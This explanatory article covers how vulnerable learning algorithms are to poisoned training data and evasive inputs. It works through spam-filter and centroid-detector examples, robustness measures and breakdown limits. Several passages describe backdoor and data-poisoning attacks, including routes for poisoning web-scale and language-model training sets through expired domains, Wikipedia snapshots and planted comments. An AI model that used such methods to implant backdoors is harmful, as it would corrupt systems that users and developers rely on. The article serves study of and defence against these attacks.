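# Measuring how vulnerable a learning algorithm is to poisoned training data and evasive inputs

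## What does it mean to measure the security of a learner?

A learning algorithm builds a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Mail providers use such algorithms to filter spam and network operators use them to detect intrusions, and in both cases some people profit when the rule fails. Those people can corrupt the examples the algorithm trains on (poisoning) or, once the rule is in use, disguise the inputs they want it to mislabel (evasion). Measuring the security of a learning algorithm means quantifying how much harm such interference can do, or how much interference a given harm requires.

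The field that studies this question is called adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a simple spam filter, and disputes the common belief that the field began in 2014 with image-recognition networks. Much of the vocabulary comes from before 2014, and spam filtering is still the easiest example to learn it from.

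### A spam filter with three words

A simple spam filter might count only three words, turning each email into a list of numbers $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3)$ that records how often "prize", "free" and "meeting" occur. Each count is a feature. A training set is a collection of such lists with their correct labels, say $y = +1$ for spam and $y = -1$ for legitimate mail. The learner is the procedure that takes the training set and returns a classifier, the rule that labels new mail.

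The classifier here is linear. It multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

$$2x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3 > 1.5 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{spam}$$

"Claim your free prize" scores 2 + 1 = 3 and goes to the spam folder. "Are you free for the meeting?" scores 1 − 2 = −1 and reaches the inbox. An email's margin measures how safely the classifier gets it right, and equals the label times the score minus the threshold, $y(s - t)$. The margin is 1.5 for the first message and 2.5 for the second. A negative margin means the classifier made a mistake. Dividing the margin by the length of the weight vector, here $\sqrt{4+1+4} = 3$, gives the geometric distance from the boundary between the two classes, so the prize message is only 0.5 from the boundary.

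A loss function measures how bad the classifier's answer is on one example. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. It is awkward to minimise because it jumps between these two values, so many learners use a smoother substitute such as the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - \text{margin})$, which is also positive for correct answers whose margin is below 1. A legitimate email that reads "Free lunch, free parking" scores 2, so its margin is −0.5, its 0-1 loss is 1 and its hinge loss is 1.5.

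What the owner of the filter cares about is the risk, the expected loss on fresh, clean email. With 0-1 loss that is the error rate. Nobody can compute it, since nobody has next year's email, so training minimises the loss on the training set in its place. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual procedure as

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda\,\rho(f)$$

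where $\ell$ is the loss and the second term is regularisation: $\rho$ measures how complicated the classifier is, for instance by the sum of its squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets the price of complication. The three weights above cost $9\lambda$. Without that price, a rare word that happened to occur in one stubborn spam message could receive an enormous weight just to remove one last training error. Regularisation exists to prevent this kind of overfitting, but it also limits how far a handful of odd examples can bend the rule, whoever put them there.

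### Tampering before training and after it

Evasion does not change the classifier. If a spammer adds one word, "meeting", to "Claim your free prize", the message's score drops from 3 to 1, which is below the threshold, so the message gets through.

Poisoning changes the classifier itself. Suppose the learner bases the weight of the word "meeting" on the share of spam among the training messages that contain it. If 2 of 40 such messages are spam, the share is 5%, and the word counts strongly in a message's favour. A hostile competitor then sends 60 junk messages that all contain the word, and the user correctly marks them as spam. At the next retraining, the share rises to 62%, and the classifier starts marking real mail about meetings as spam.

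That attack is a small version of one on SpamBayes, a real filter that scores words from their counts. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe sending it emails that contain a whole dictionary, so that after training it treats nearly every word as more suspicious. An attacker uses such indiscriminate poisoning to make the classifier bad in general, perhaps until the user switches it off. A targeted poisoner wants one particular mistake and doesn't need the classifier to fail elsewhere. In the SpamBayes version, the attacker guesses some of the words in one expected email, such as a rival's bid for a contract, and sends junk containing those words so that the filter blocks that email.

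In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training messages that carry an odd string (the trigger), such as a fake reference number, all with the label "legitimate". The trained filter then behaves normally on ordinary mail but lets through any spam that carries the string. The current standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list availability poisoning (their name for the indiscriminate kind), targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning. They point out that backdoors are unusual because the attacker must place the trigger in both the training data and the test input.

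### Why a good test score is no evidence

The ordinary way to judge a classifier is to hold back part of the data, train on the rest and count the mistakes on the held-back part. This estimates the risk well only if the training data, the test data and the data met in service all come from the same source, a condition called stationarity. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) observe in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that more elaborate procedures such as cross-validation have the same limit, because they only reshuffle one collection of data. An adversary who reacts to the classifier violates stationarity by changing the source of the data.

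Suppose the filter classifies 970 of 1,000 held-out emails correctly. None of the senders knew the filter's weights, so this 97% accuracy does not measure how well the filter resists an attacker who does. Accuracy would still be 97% even if adding one word to each spam message in the sample would get them all past the filter. Targeted poisoning that flips the classification of one email in the sample changes accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and a backdoor doesn't change it, because no held-out email contains the trigger. Accuracy is even more misleading if the data was poisoned before it was split, because the held-out set then contains poisoned examples too, and a classifier that has learned from the poison is scored as correct on them.

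Indiscriminate poisoning is a partial exception because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, it usually lowers accuracy enough for routine monitoring to reveal it. But the owner can't tell from that drop how much damage a better attack would have done. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) argue more generally that security concerns events that might happen, however rarely, so no average over observed events can settle whether a learner is secure. They conclude that experiments cannot establish security and that theory is needed.

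### What a security claim has to state

"This filter is secure" is too vague to be true or false. A checkable claim would be that an attacker cannot push the share of legitimate mail that gets blocked above 10% if they know the learner and the training set, can add at most 100 messages to the 10,000 already there, and want to block legitimate mail. If any of these conditions changes, the 10% limit may no longer hold.

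Measuring a learner's security starts with the attacker's goal. Barreno and colleagues, extending a scheme they first published in 2006, classify attacks by influence, type of violation, and specificity. Influence separates causative attacks, which act on the training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit a classifier as it stands. These correspond roughly to poisoning and evasion. An integrity violation gets something harmful past the classifier, while an availability violation makes it reject what it should accept or otherwise renders it useless. Specificity ranges from attacks on one chosen input to attacks on any input. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts secrets from the system, and the NIST taxonomy includes all three types of violation.

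Biggio and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and any feedback the classifier gives to queries. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows all of these, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing, and grey-box in between. Even a black-box attacker usually knows something. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking a network that tells animals apart knows it was trained on pictures of animals. How much knowledge to assume is a matter of judgement. Kerckhoffs' principle, borrowed from cryptography, is that security must not depend on keeping the method secret, which is a reason to assume a lot. Huang and colleagues accept the principle but warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make the analysis needlessly pessimistic.

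The claim must also state the attacker's effort and the resulting damage. Effort may be measured by the number of planted emails, the number of queries, the distance that an input has to move, or money. Damage may be the rise in the overall error rate, the share of spam that gets through, or the fate of one email. Barreno and colleagues usually make the convenient assumption that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, but the two amounts can differ widely. For example, a spammer may gain only one sale from a filter that its user then abandons. Evaluators seldom know the attacker's strength in advance, so they often plot damage against it, which gives a security evaluation curve instead of a single figure.

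The attacker's capability needs the most care, because there are several ways to limit control over training data, and they are not interchangeable. Four models cover most of the theory. Let the training set have $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$.

- The attacker adds $m$ examples of any content. For 100 messages added to 10,000, the poisoning budget is 100 as a count and just under 1% as a fraction. Huang and colleagues call this the insertion model and use it for SpamBayes, since a spammer composes whole messages. "Any content" usually needs trimming to a constraint set, the points that the attacker is really able to place: tricking users into marking spam as legitimate, for example, is hard.
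- The attacker moves every example a little, with $\lVert x_i' - x_i \rVert \le \delta$ for each $i$, or with a cap on the total movement. This is the alteration model. It suits a detector of abnormal network traffic, where each data point is the traffic in one slice of time and the attacker can only add to what everybody else is sending.
- The attacker flips the labels of at most $m$ examples and touches nothing else. A bribed or careless annotator fits this model. Clean-label poisoning is the reverse case, in which the attacker shapes the examples while somebody else assigns the labels.
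- The attacker may alter only certain features. The sender of an email chooses its text, but mail relays add their own routing information. This restriction normally comes on top of one of the other three.

What an attacker can do with a given budget depends on the shape of the data. In SpamBayes a message either contains a word or does not, so one email cannot shift a single word's score very far, but it can shift the scores of thousands of words at once. The traffic detector that Huang and colleagues studied had only 54 features, one for each link of a backbone network, and each could take large values. The attacker did best against this detector by changing a few features a lot. An attacker who could observe only the link where the junk traffic entered, and who added enough of it to raise the average load by 10%, increased the share of later denial-of-service attacks that escaped detection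 from 3.67% to 28%.

### From a stated attacker to a number

In *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, Laskov and Kloft (2009) proposed formally specifying the learner and the attacker's constraints, then computing the optimal attack and deriving an upper bound on its impact. Their longer 2010 treatment made the constraints a separate step. They tried the procedure on a method simple enough to follow by hand.

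The learner keeps a running average, or centroid, of network measurements, and raises an alarm at any new measurement farther than a radius $r$ from it. Traffic changes over time, so each accepted point $x$ updates the centroid $c$:

$$c' = c + \tfrac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

The attacker wants to send a malicious input $A$ that lies outside the radius. The attacker knows everything about the detector and can add training points but not change existing ones, which Kloft and Laskov describe as having "append" permission without "write" permission. The best single move is to place a point at the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the centroid to $A$. The detector accepts it, and the centroid shifts by $r/n$.

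With $r = 1$, $n = 100$ and $A$ at a distance of 3, the centroid has to move 2 units before $A$ looks normal. Each planted point moves it by 0.01, so the attacker needs only 200 points. This assumes that all the traffic in the meantime comes from the attacker.

This easy attack becomes hopeless if the attacker model also limits the attacker to 10% of the traffic. Honest measurements scatter around the original centre, and each one pulls the centroid back by $c/n$ on average. The two pulls balance where $0.1\,r = 0.9\,c$, so $c = r/9$, or about 0.11. On average the centroid never gets beyond that point, however long the attack lasts, and an input 3 units away stays out of reach. To shift the centroid by 2 units, the attacker would need two thirds of the traffic.

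The calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting all the honest traffic. But as the centroid drifts, some honest points fall outside the radius and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyze the case where the operator caps the false alarm rate. Their experiments on real web traffic agreed closely with their theoretical bounds.

### What an attack proves and what a proof proves

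Most published measurements stop before the last step of the recipe. Researchers devise an attack, run it and report the damage. Such a result says something definite, but in one direction only. Write $R(a)$ for the risk after an attack $a$, and $R^*$ for the risk after the worst attack that the attacker model allows. Then for any attack that somebody has actually run, and any limit $U$ that somebody has proved,

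$$R(a) \;\le\; R^* \;\le\; U$$

If 100 poisoned messages raise a filter's error rate from 3% to 12%, the worst-case error rate for 100 messages is at least 12%. A better choice of messages might raise it to 25%. If a theorem shows that no choice of 100 messages can push the error rate above 30%, the worst case is between 12% and 30%, and the width of that interval measures the remaining uncertainty. A failed attack is almost no evidence of safety, because it leaves the lower bound at the 3% error rate the filter had without poisoning.

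The literature does not always distinguish upper bounds from lower bounds. Biggio and Roli write that white-box attacks provide "empirical upper bounds" on the loss of performance. An attacker who knows everything can do at least as much harm as one who knows less, but a white-box attack gives an upper bound only if it is the best possible one. For most modern classifiers, finding the best attack is a hard optimisation problem that researchers solve approximately, so the attack they use may understate the worst-case loss. The history of defences against evasion supports this. Vassilev and colleagues recall a study in which attacks designed specifically for 13 published defences got around all of them.

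A proof of an upper bound on error covers only the attacker described in its assumptions, and the bound may be as loose as 100%, which is true of every classifier. Such proofs are also scarce, and Vassilev and colleagues report that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers expect. For some learners, one can prove that no attack within a stated budget changes a particular prediction. Such a proof is called a certificate.

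### How much training data can an attacker really control?

All of these numbers depend on a budget, and a budget of 1% or 10% means little unless an attacker could obtain it. Attackers have long been able to poison systems that keep learning after release from whatever users send. In a NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues cite the Microsoft chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016; campaigns of millions of emails meant to mistrain Gmail's spam filter; and a batch of doctored ransomware samples that misled the malware service VirusTotal. Even so, they consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, because it requires some control over training.

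Training models on the open web has weakened that reassurance. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and that whoever trains a model downloads the pictures later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anybody can buy them and serve different pictures. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60 a year. In a simulated attack, replacing 1,000 images made a trained model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. Comparing the two figures slightly overstates what $60 buys, because the experimenters picked their 1,000 images for suitable captions from domains costing up to $1,000 in total, though almost anybody could afford either sum.

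An attacker could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Moderators normally remove vandalism within a few minutes, but many training sets use official snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit a page just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit after moderators had removed it from the live site.

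Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used the domain trick and found none. They also told the maintainers, and six of the ten collections in the study adopted checks that compare each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. Three collections released after the paper's first version still lacked fingerprints.

Later work measures an attacker's control of the training data by the number of documents instead of the fraction. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The number of poisoned documents the attack needed hardly changed, even though the largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest. Stating the attacker's control as a percentage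 can therefore make a large model look safer than it is.

The newest estimate of how much an outsider can get into such a training set comes from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), which followed a planted public comment through each stage between a web page and a finished training set. Of the pages sampled from a large public web crawl, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives 0.13% of all crawled pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of one modern training collection (0.067%). This is an upper limit that assumes the attacker comments everywhere, and it was measured by inserting text into stored copies of pages because live tests would have harmed real sites. To land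 250 documents, the number the paper takes from Souly and colleagues as enough for a backdoor, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Online advertisements did not work because their text never appears in what the crawler saves.

An attacker can get poison into the training data and still do little damage. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, and the models came to prefer that company. Subsequent training on clean instructions removed much of this bias, and more of it in larger models. About 40% of the bias remained at 65 million parameters, and less than 15% at 709 million.

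## How far does corrupted training data turn a classifier?

Whether planted data does any damage depends on how strongly the learner reacts to it. Statisticians studied this problem decades before anyone poisoned a spam filter, because ordinary data also contain bad values, such as a misplaced decimal point or a reading from a broken sensor. In 1960 John Tukey warned that methods which are optimal under ideal assumptions can do badly when data deviate even slightly from them. Such warnings led to the field of robust statistics, which supplies the oldest measure of exposure to poisoning. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, recommended the field's measures to designers of secure learners. A year later, Nelson and two colleagues objected to using these measures on classifiers and proposed a replacement.

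### The pull of a single point

Nine measurements, the whole numbers from 1 to 9, have a mean of 5 and a median, or middle value, of 5. Adding a tenth measurement of 1,000 raises the mean to 104.5 but the median only to 5.5, halfway between 5 and 6. If the bad value is a million, the mean exceeds 100,000 and the median is still 5.5.

The influence function turns this comparison into a formula. Suppose that a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the data comes from a well-behaved distribution $F$ and the remaining fraction $\epsilon$ from an unknown source, which the analyst treats as hostile. Put all of the contamination at a single point $z$, and write $\Delta_z$ for the distribution that always returns $z$. If $H$ is the procedure and $H(F)$ is its result on clean data, then

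$$IF(z; H, F) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{H\big((1-\epsilon)F + \epsilon \Delta_z\big) - H(F)}{\epsilon}$$

This is the shift in the result per unit of contamination, for a very small amount of contamination.

Contamination changes the mean from $\mu$ to $(1-\epsilon)\mu + \epsilon z$. The shift is $\epsilon(z-\mu)$, so the influence function is $z-\mu$, which grows without limit as the attacker moves $z$ away from $\mu$.

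For the median, let $F$ be the standard normal distribution, whose median is 0, and put the contamination at a point $z$ above the middle. Half of all the data lies below the new median $m$, and all of that half is clean, so $(1-\epsilon)\Phi(m) = \tfrac12$, where $\Phi(m)$ is the share of clean data below $m$. For small $\epsilon$, this makes $\Phi(m)$ about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}$. The normal curve has a height of 0.399 at its centre, so $\Phi(m)$ is also about $\tfrac12 + 0.399\,m$, which gives $m \approx 1.25\,\epsilon$. This shift depends on which side of the middle $z$ is on but not on how far away it is, so the influence function is $+1.25$ for points above the middle and $-1.25$ for points below it. With 1% contamination at $z = 1{,}000$, the mean moves by 10 and the median by about 0.013.

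The largest absolute value of the influence function over all $z$ is called the gross-error sensitivity. It is infinite for the mean and 1.25 for the median. Statisticians traditionally take a finite value as a sign of robustness, but a finite value need not be small. A bad point one standard deviation from the centre shifts the median by $1.25\,\epsilon$ and the mean by $\epsilon$. Nelson also describes a fundamental trade-off between efficiency and robustness. The median is less precise than the mean on clean normal data, where the median of about 157 measurements is as precise as the mean of 100.

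The formula is an idealisation for very large samples, and real samples can behave worse. Croux (1998), in *Limit behavior of the empirical influence function of the median*, proved that the influence of one observation on the median of an actual sample is not a consistent estimate of the theoretical value, and concluded that the median is less robust to single outliers than commonly believed. For example, adding one high value to the measurements 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 15, 16, 17 and 18 moves the median from 5 to 10, because the median moves halfway across the gap next to it, however wide that gap is.

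The influence function also assumes that the attacker adds points. An attacker who can shift every measurement by $\delta$ moves both the mean and the median by $\delta$, so the median is no more robust than the mean against this attack. Lai and Bayraktar's *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators* defines a separate adversarial influence function for attackers who see the whole data set and can alter every value in it.

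### Why a finite influence is too easy for a classifier

A learner also turns data into a result, its weight vector, so one can calculate its influence function. Nelson cites Christmann and Steinwart (2004), who found that certain common loss functions, with proper regularisation, give learners a bounded influence function. A bounded kernel helps to bound it. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs and allows a linear method to draw curved boundaries. The popular radial basis function (RBF) kernel never exceeds 1.

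In a short workshop paper, *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments*, Nelson, Biggio and Laskov (2011) objected that if either the inputs or the parameters are bounded, every classifier counts as robust by this standard. For example, pixel brightness is limited to between 0 and 255, so poisoned images can move an average of images only a finite distance. Similarly, a linear classifier can be rescaled so that its weight vector has length 1 without changing any labels, and two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. An attack that makes the classifier mislabel everything it used to get right therefore moves the weights by only a finite amount, and the classifier still counts as robust.

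"Every" is slightly too strong, because the influence function is a rate and can be infinite. If half the values in a data set are 0 and half are 1, the smallest contamination moves the median to one side, and dividing that finite jump by a vanishing $\epsilon$ gives an infinite rate. The objection still holds for learners that respond smoothly to their data.

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2014), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues trained an SVM with the bounded RBF kernel on 200 artificial points. Flipping 20 of the labels raised its error on 800 clean test points from 2.5% to 21.75%. They explain that a bounded kernel limits the influence of extreme feature values but does not protect against an attacker who changes only labels.

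### Splitting the error into three parts

Nelson, Biggio and Laskov instead build the corruption into the risk itself. Their analysis compares four classifiers. Let $f_{\text{best}}$ be the best rule of any kind, and $f_{\text{family}}$ the best rule of the type that the learner can produce, such as the best linear rule. Let $f_{\text{clean}}$ be the rule that the learner produces from a clean training set, and $f_{\text{pois}}$ the rule it produces once the attacker has corrupted that set. With $R$ for the risk on clean data, the expected excess risk is

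$$\mathbb{E}[R(f_{\text{pois}})] - R(f_{\text{best}}) = \underbrace{R(f_{\text{family}}) - R(f_{\text{best}})}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(f_{\text{clean}}) - R(f_{\text{family}})]}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(f_{\text{pois}}) - R(f_{\text{clean}})]}_{\text{robustness}}$$

The intermediate risks cancel, so the equation is always true. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training sets the learner might have received and any random choices the attacker makes.

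Suppose the best possible spam filter misclassifies 1% of email, the best linear filter 2%, the filter trained on clean data 3%, and the filter trained on poisoned data 12%. The excess risk is 11 percentage points, of which approximation accounts for 1, estimation for 1 and robustness for 9. Collecting more clean data reduces the estimation component, because the learner gets closer to the best linear filter. It doesn't necessarily reduce the robustness component if the attacker's share of the data stays the same. For example, a fraction $\epsilon$ of points at $z$ moves a mean by $\epsilon(z-\mu)$ in a data set of any size. The robustness component can be negative, because poison occasionally improves a badly trained classifier.

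Calculating this component directly requires the true label of every input. The 0-1 loss offers a way around that, because it obeys the triangle inequality. If the poisoned classifier mislabels an input, then either it disagrees with the clean classifier on that input or the clean classifier mislabels it too. In symbols, with $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise,

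$$\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{pois}}(x) \neq y] \;\le\; \mathbb{1}[f_{\text{pois}}(x) \neq f_{\text{clean}}(x)] + \mathbb{1}[f_{\text{clean}}(x) \neq y]$$

Averaging over fresh inputs and moving the last term to the left gives

$$R(f_{\text{pois}}) - R(f_{\text{clean}}) \;\le\; P\big(f_{\text{pois}}(x) \neq f_{\text{clean}}(x)\big)$$

so the robustness component is at most the expected probability that the two classifiers disagree. The true labels have disappeared. The price is that the bound counts every disagreement as harm, including those where the poisoned classifier happens to correct an old mistake. In the spam example, where the error rate rises from 3% to 12%, the two filters disagree on at least 9% of email. They could disagree on as much as 15%, if the poisoned filter fixes all of the old mistakes and makes 12% new ones.

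### From disagreement to an angle

The probability of disagreement still depends on how the inputs are distributed. Nelson, Biggio and Laskov remove that dependence by assuming inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Xiao and colleagues call this assumption "agnostic" because it uses no knowledge of the real data.

A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin labels $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$, so only the direction of $x$ affects its label. In two dimensions, the boundary is a straight line at right angles to the weight vector $w$. If poisoning turns $w$ by an angle $\theta$, the line also turns by $\theta$ and sweeps out two wedges on opposite sides of the origin. Only inputs in these wedges change label. The wedges take up $2\theta$ of the full circle of $2\pi$, a share of $\theta/\pi$.

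The same formula holds with any number of features. Only the part of $x$ that lies in the plane of the two weight vectors affects whether the classifiers disagree. If the direction of $x$ is uniformly random, then so is the direction of its shadow on that plane, and the problem is two-dimensional again. Learning theorists already knew the formula: Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni, whom the 2011 paper cites, used it to analyse the perceptron, an early linear learner. The resulting measure of robustness is

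$$\frac{1}{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\arccos \frac{w_{\text{clean}} \cdot w_{\text{pois}}}{\lVert w_{\text{clean}} \rVert \, \lVert w_{\text{pois}} \rVert}\right]$$

or in words, the expected angle between the two weight vectors, divided by $\pi$ (or by 180 if the angle is in degrees). A score of 0 means that the poison has not turned the classifier at all. At 0.5 the two classifiers agree only as often as two coin tosses, and at 1 they always disagree. Unlike the question of whether an influence is finite, this scale separates a slight disturbance from a complete reversal.

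### One poisoned point, worked through

Suppose a training set contains ten positive points with mean $(1, 0)$ and ten negative points with mean $(-1, 0)$. The learner's weight vector is the positive mean minus the negative mean, and its decision boundary always passes through the origin. On clean data the weight vector is $(2, 0)$, so the classifier uses only the first feature.

The attacker adds one point at $(1, 11)$ with a positive label. The mean of the eleven positive points becomes

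$$\left(\frac{10 \cdot 1 + 1}{11},\; \frac{10 \cdot 0 + 11}{11}\right) = (1, 1)$$

and the weight vector becomes $(2, 1)$. The tangent of the angle between $(2,0)$ and $(2,1)$ is $1/2$, so the angle is 26.6 degrees and the score is $26.6/180 = 0.148$. One point in 21 has turned the classifier far enough to change the label of about 15% of all directions.

Suppose the second feature cannot exceed 1, perhaps because it records whether a word is present. If the first feature is 1, the attacker's best point is $(1, 1)$. This point moves the second coordinate of the positive mean to only $1/11$, so the angle is 2.6 degrees and the score drops to about 0.014, a tenth of what it was. The learner hasn't changed, so the drop comes from the limit on the attacker's input, as with the clipped influence of a bounded mean.

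The median of each feature is a standard robust alternative to the mean, and it protects the learner even without that limit if the clean second features are all 0. The median of ten zeros and one 11 is 0, so the weight vector stays on the first axis and the score is 0. If the clean values were spread out, the median would move to a neighbouring value and the classifier would turn a little.

These scores depend on the attacker as well as the learner, so the expectation in the formula is undefined until the attacker is specified. An attacker with no limits can place the positive point at $(-32, 0)$, which moves the positive mean to $(-2, 0)$ and the weight vector to $(-1, 0)$. This reverses the classifier, for a score of 1. If both features must lie between −1 and 1, the attacker's best single positive point is $(-1, 1)$, for a score of about 0.016.

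Random sampling can tilt the weight vector even without poison. If the second feature of the clean points varied with a standard deviation of 1, drawing ten points per class at random would typically tilt the vector by about 13 degrees, for a score of 0.07. This tilt belongs to the estimation component and is five times as large as the tilt from the poison at $(1, 1)$.

### When the angle and the error come apart

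In the worked example, the score of 0.148 does not necessarily mean that the poisoned classifier makes extra mistakes. If all the clean points are at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, the poisoned classifier outputs $2$ and $-2$ for them and labels every one correctly. The robustness component is then zero, because no clean input falls in the wedges.

The true error depends on how far the clean data spread along the second axis. Suppose the first feature is always 1 or −1 and the second follows a normal distribution around 0. The poisoned classifier mislabels a positive point when its second feature is below −2. This happens 2.3% of the time with a standard deviation of 1, and 31% of the time, twice the angular score, with a standard deviation of 4. So the angular score is not an upper bound on the damage unless the inputs are uniform in direction. The earlier inequality holds only for the probability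 of disagreement under the real distribution.

The measure also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the second feature is a length in millimetres and somebody converts it to centimetres. The poisoned weight vector must become $(2, 10)$ to give every input the same label as before, while the clean one remains $(2, 0)$. The angle between them is now 79 degrees and the score 0.437, even though neither classifier labels any input differently. The measure only makes sense after the features have comparable scales.

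The measure is also restricted to boundaries through the origin. The spam filter with weights $(2, 1, -2)$ had a threshold of 1.5. Poison that raised the threshold to 3.5 without changing the weights would let through "Claim your free prize", which scores 3, but the angle would be zero. A common trick is to add a feature that always equals 1 and treat the threshold as its weight. This gives an angle of 23 degrees and a score of 0.127, but real inputs all have the same value for the extra feature, so their directions cannot be uniform.

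A turn that causes no errors on clean data can still make evasion easier. If the attacker moves the poison point from $(1, 11)$ to $(1, 220)$, the weight vector becomes $(2, 20)$, at an angle $\theta$ of 84 degrees to the clean one. The classifier still labels $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ correctly, but their distance from the boundary, $\cos\theta$, falls from 1 to 0.1, so a change one tenth as large can push them across. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016) describes the same geometry in unpoisoned classifiers. For linear classifiers, its measure of vulnerability reduces to the angle between the weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. If the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary, vulnerability can grow without limit while accuracy stays the same. In the worked example, the clean weight vector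 points in the nearest-centroid direction, so $\theta$ measures both the effect of the poisoning and this vulnerability to evasion.

This is one benefit of the uniform distribution, which gives weight to regions that contain no past data. If positive means spam, the clean classifier in the example catches a message at $(1, -3)$ and the poisoned one lets it through. The angle reflects this difference, but a test set confined to the first axis would not reveal it. The angle is also easy to compute, since it requires only the two weight vectors and no labelled test data. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar measure of orientation alongside the speed at which learners pick up backdoors.

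Xiao and colleagues provide some evidence on how well the angle works as a proxy for error. One of their attacks on SVMs tries many sets of label flips and keeps the one that turns the weight vector the most. Another searches for groups of flips that together raise the error itself. A third picks labels at random and keeps the best of ten attempts. Each attack flips 20 of 200 training labels, on one data set that a straight line can separate and one that needs a curve. The table gives the percentage of clean test points misclassified after each attack.

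| True boundary and kernel | No attack | Flips chosen by angle | Flips chosen by error | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear kernel | 2.25 | 5.13 | 10.00 | 5.50 |
| Straight, RBF kernel | 2.25 | 16.38 | 11.88 | 5.50 |
| Curved, linear kernel | 25.50 | 25.00 | 27.50 | 25.75 |
| Curved, RBF kernel | 2.50 | 8.63 | 21.75 | 5.88 |

The angle-based attack gave inconsistent results. It did slightly less damage than random flips in the first row, did the most damage of any attack in the second, and left the SVM half a percentage point more accurate than before in the third. This may be partly because the search doesn't guarantee the largest possible angle. The angle may also be a less reliable measure with an RBF kernel, because the hyperplane then lies in a derived space where any two inputs are less than 90 degrees apart. The inputs therefore occupy only one part of the sphere,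 while the uniform distribution would cover it evenly. The attack did better on five real data sets, causing about as much damage as the direct search on two of them, with far less computation.

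## How much corrupted data does it take to break a learner?

An angle or an error rate measures how much damage a given attack does. Another measure is the attacker's budget, which is the amount of corrupted data needed to cause a chosen level of damage. The larger the budget needed, the more secure the learner.

Robust statistics has an old measure of this kind, the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of bad data that can push a result as far as the attacker likes. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single bad value can move it anywhere. The median has a breakdown point of 50%. If an attacker adds eight enormous values to the whole numbers from 1 to 9 in the earlier example, the median of the seventeen values is 9, which is still a genuine measurement. A ninth enormous value puts the median halfway between 9 and a number the attacker chose, so the attacker can move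 it as far as they like. No sensible estimate of the centre has a higher breakdown point, because when half the data is bad, nobody can tell from the data alone which half is genuine.

The breakdown point does not measure smaller harm, such as when eight bad values had already moved the median from 5 to 9. Like the influence function, it also suits classifiers badly because an error rate cannot go to infinity, so somebody has to decide how much error counts as broken.

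### The share at which no guarantee survives

In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked what share of bad examples any learner could tolerate and still keep its error below a chosen level $e$. Their learner requests examples one at a time. Each request returns an honest example with probability $1-\nu$, and with probability $\nu$ it returns whatever the attacker likes. The attacker knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learner, and has unlimited computing power. The learner must succeed with high probability on every possible distribution. For all but trivial learning problems, this is impossible once

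$$\nu \ge \frac{e}{1+e}$$

For $e = 0.1$ the limit is $0.1/1.1$, or about 9.1%, and for $e = 0.01$ it is 0.99%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the limit holds for any sample size.

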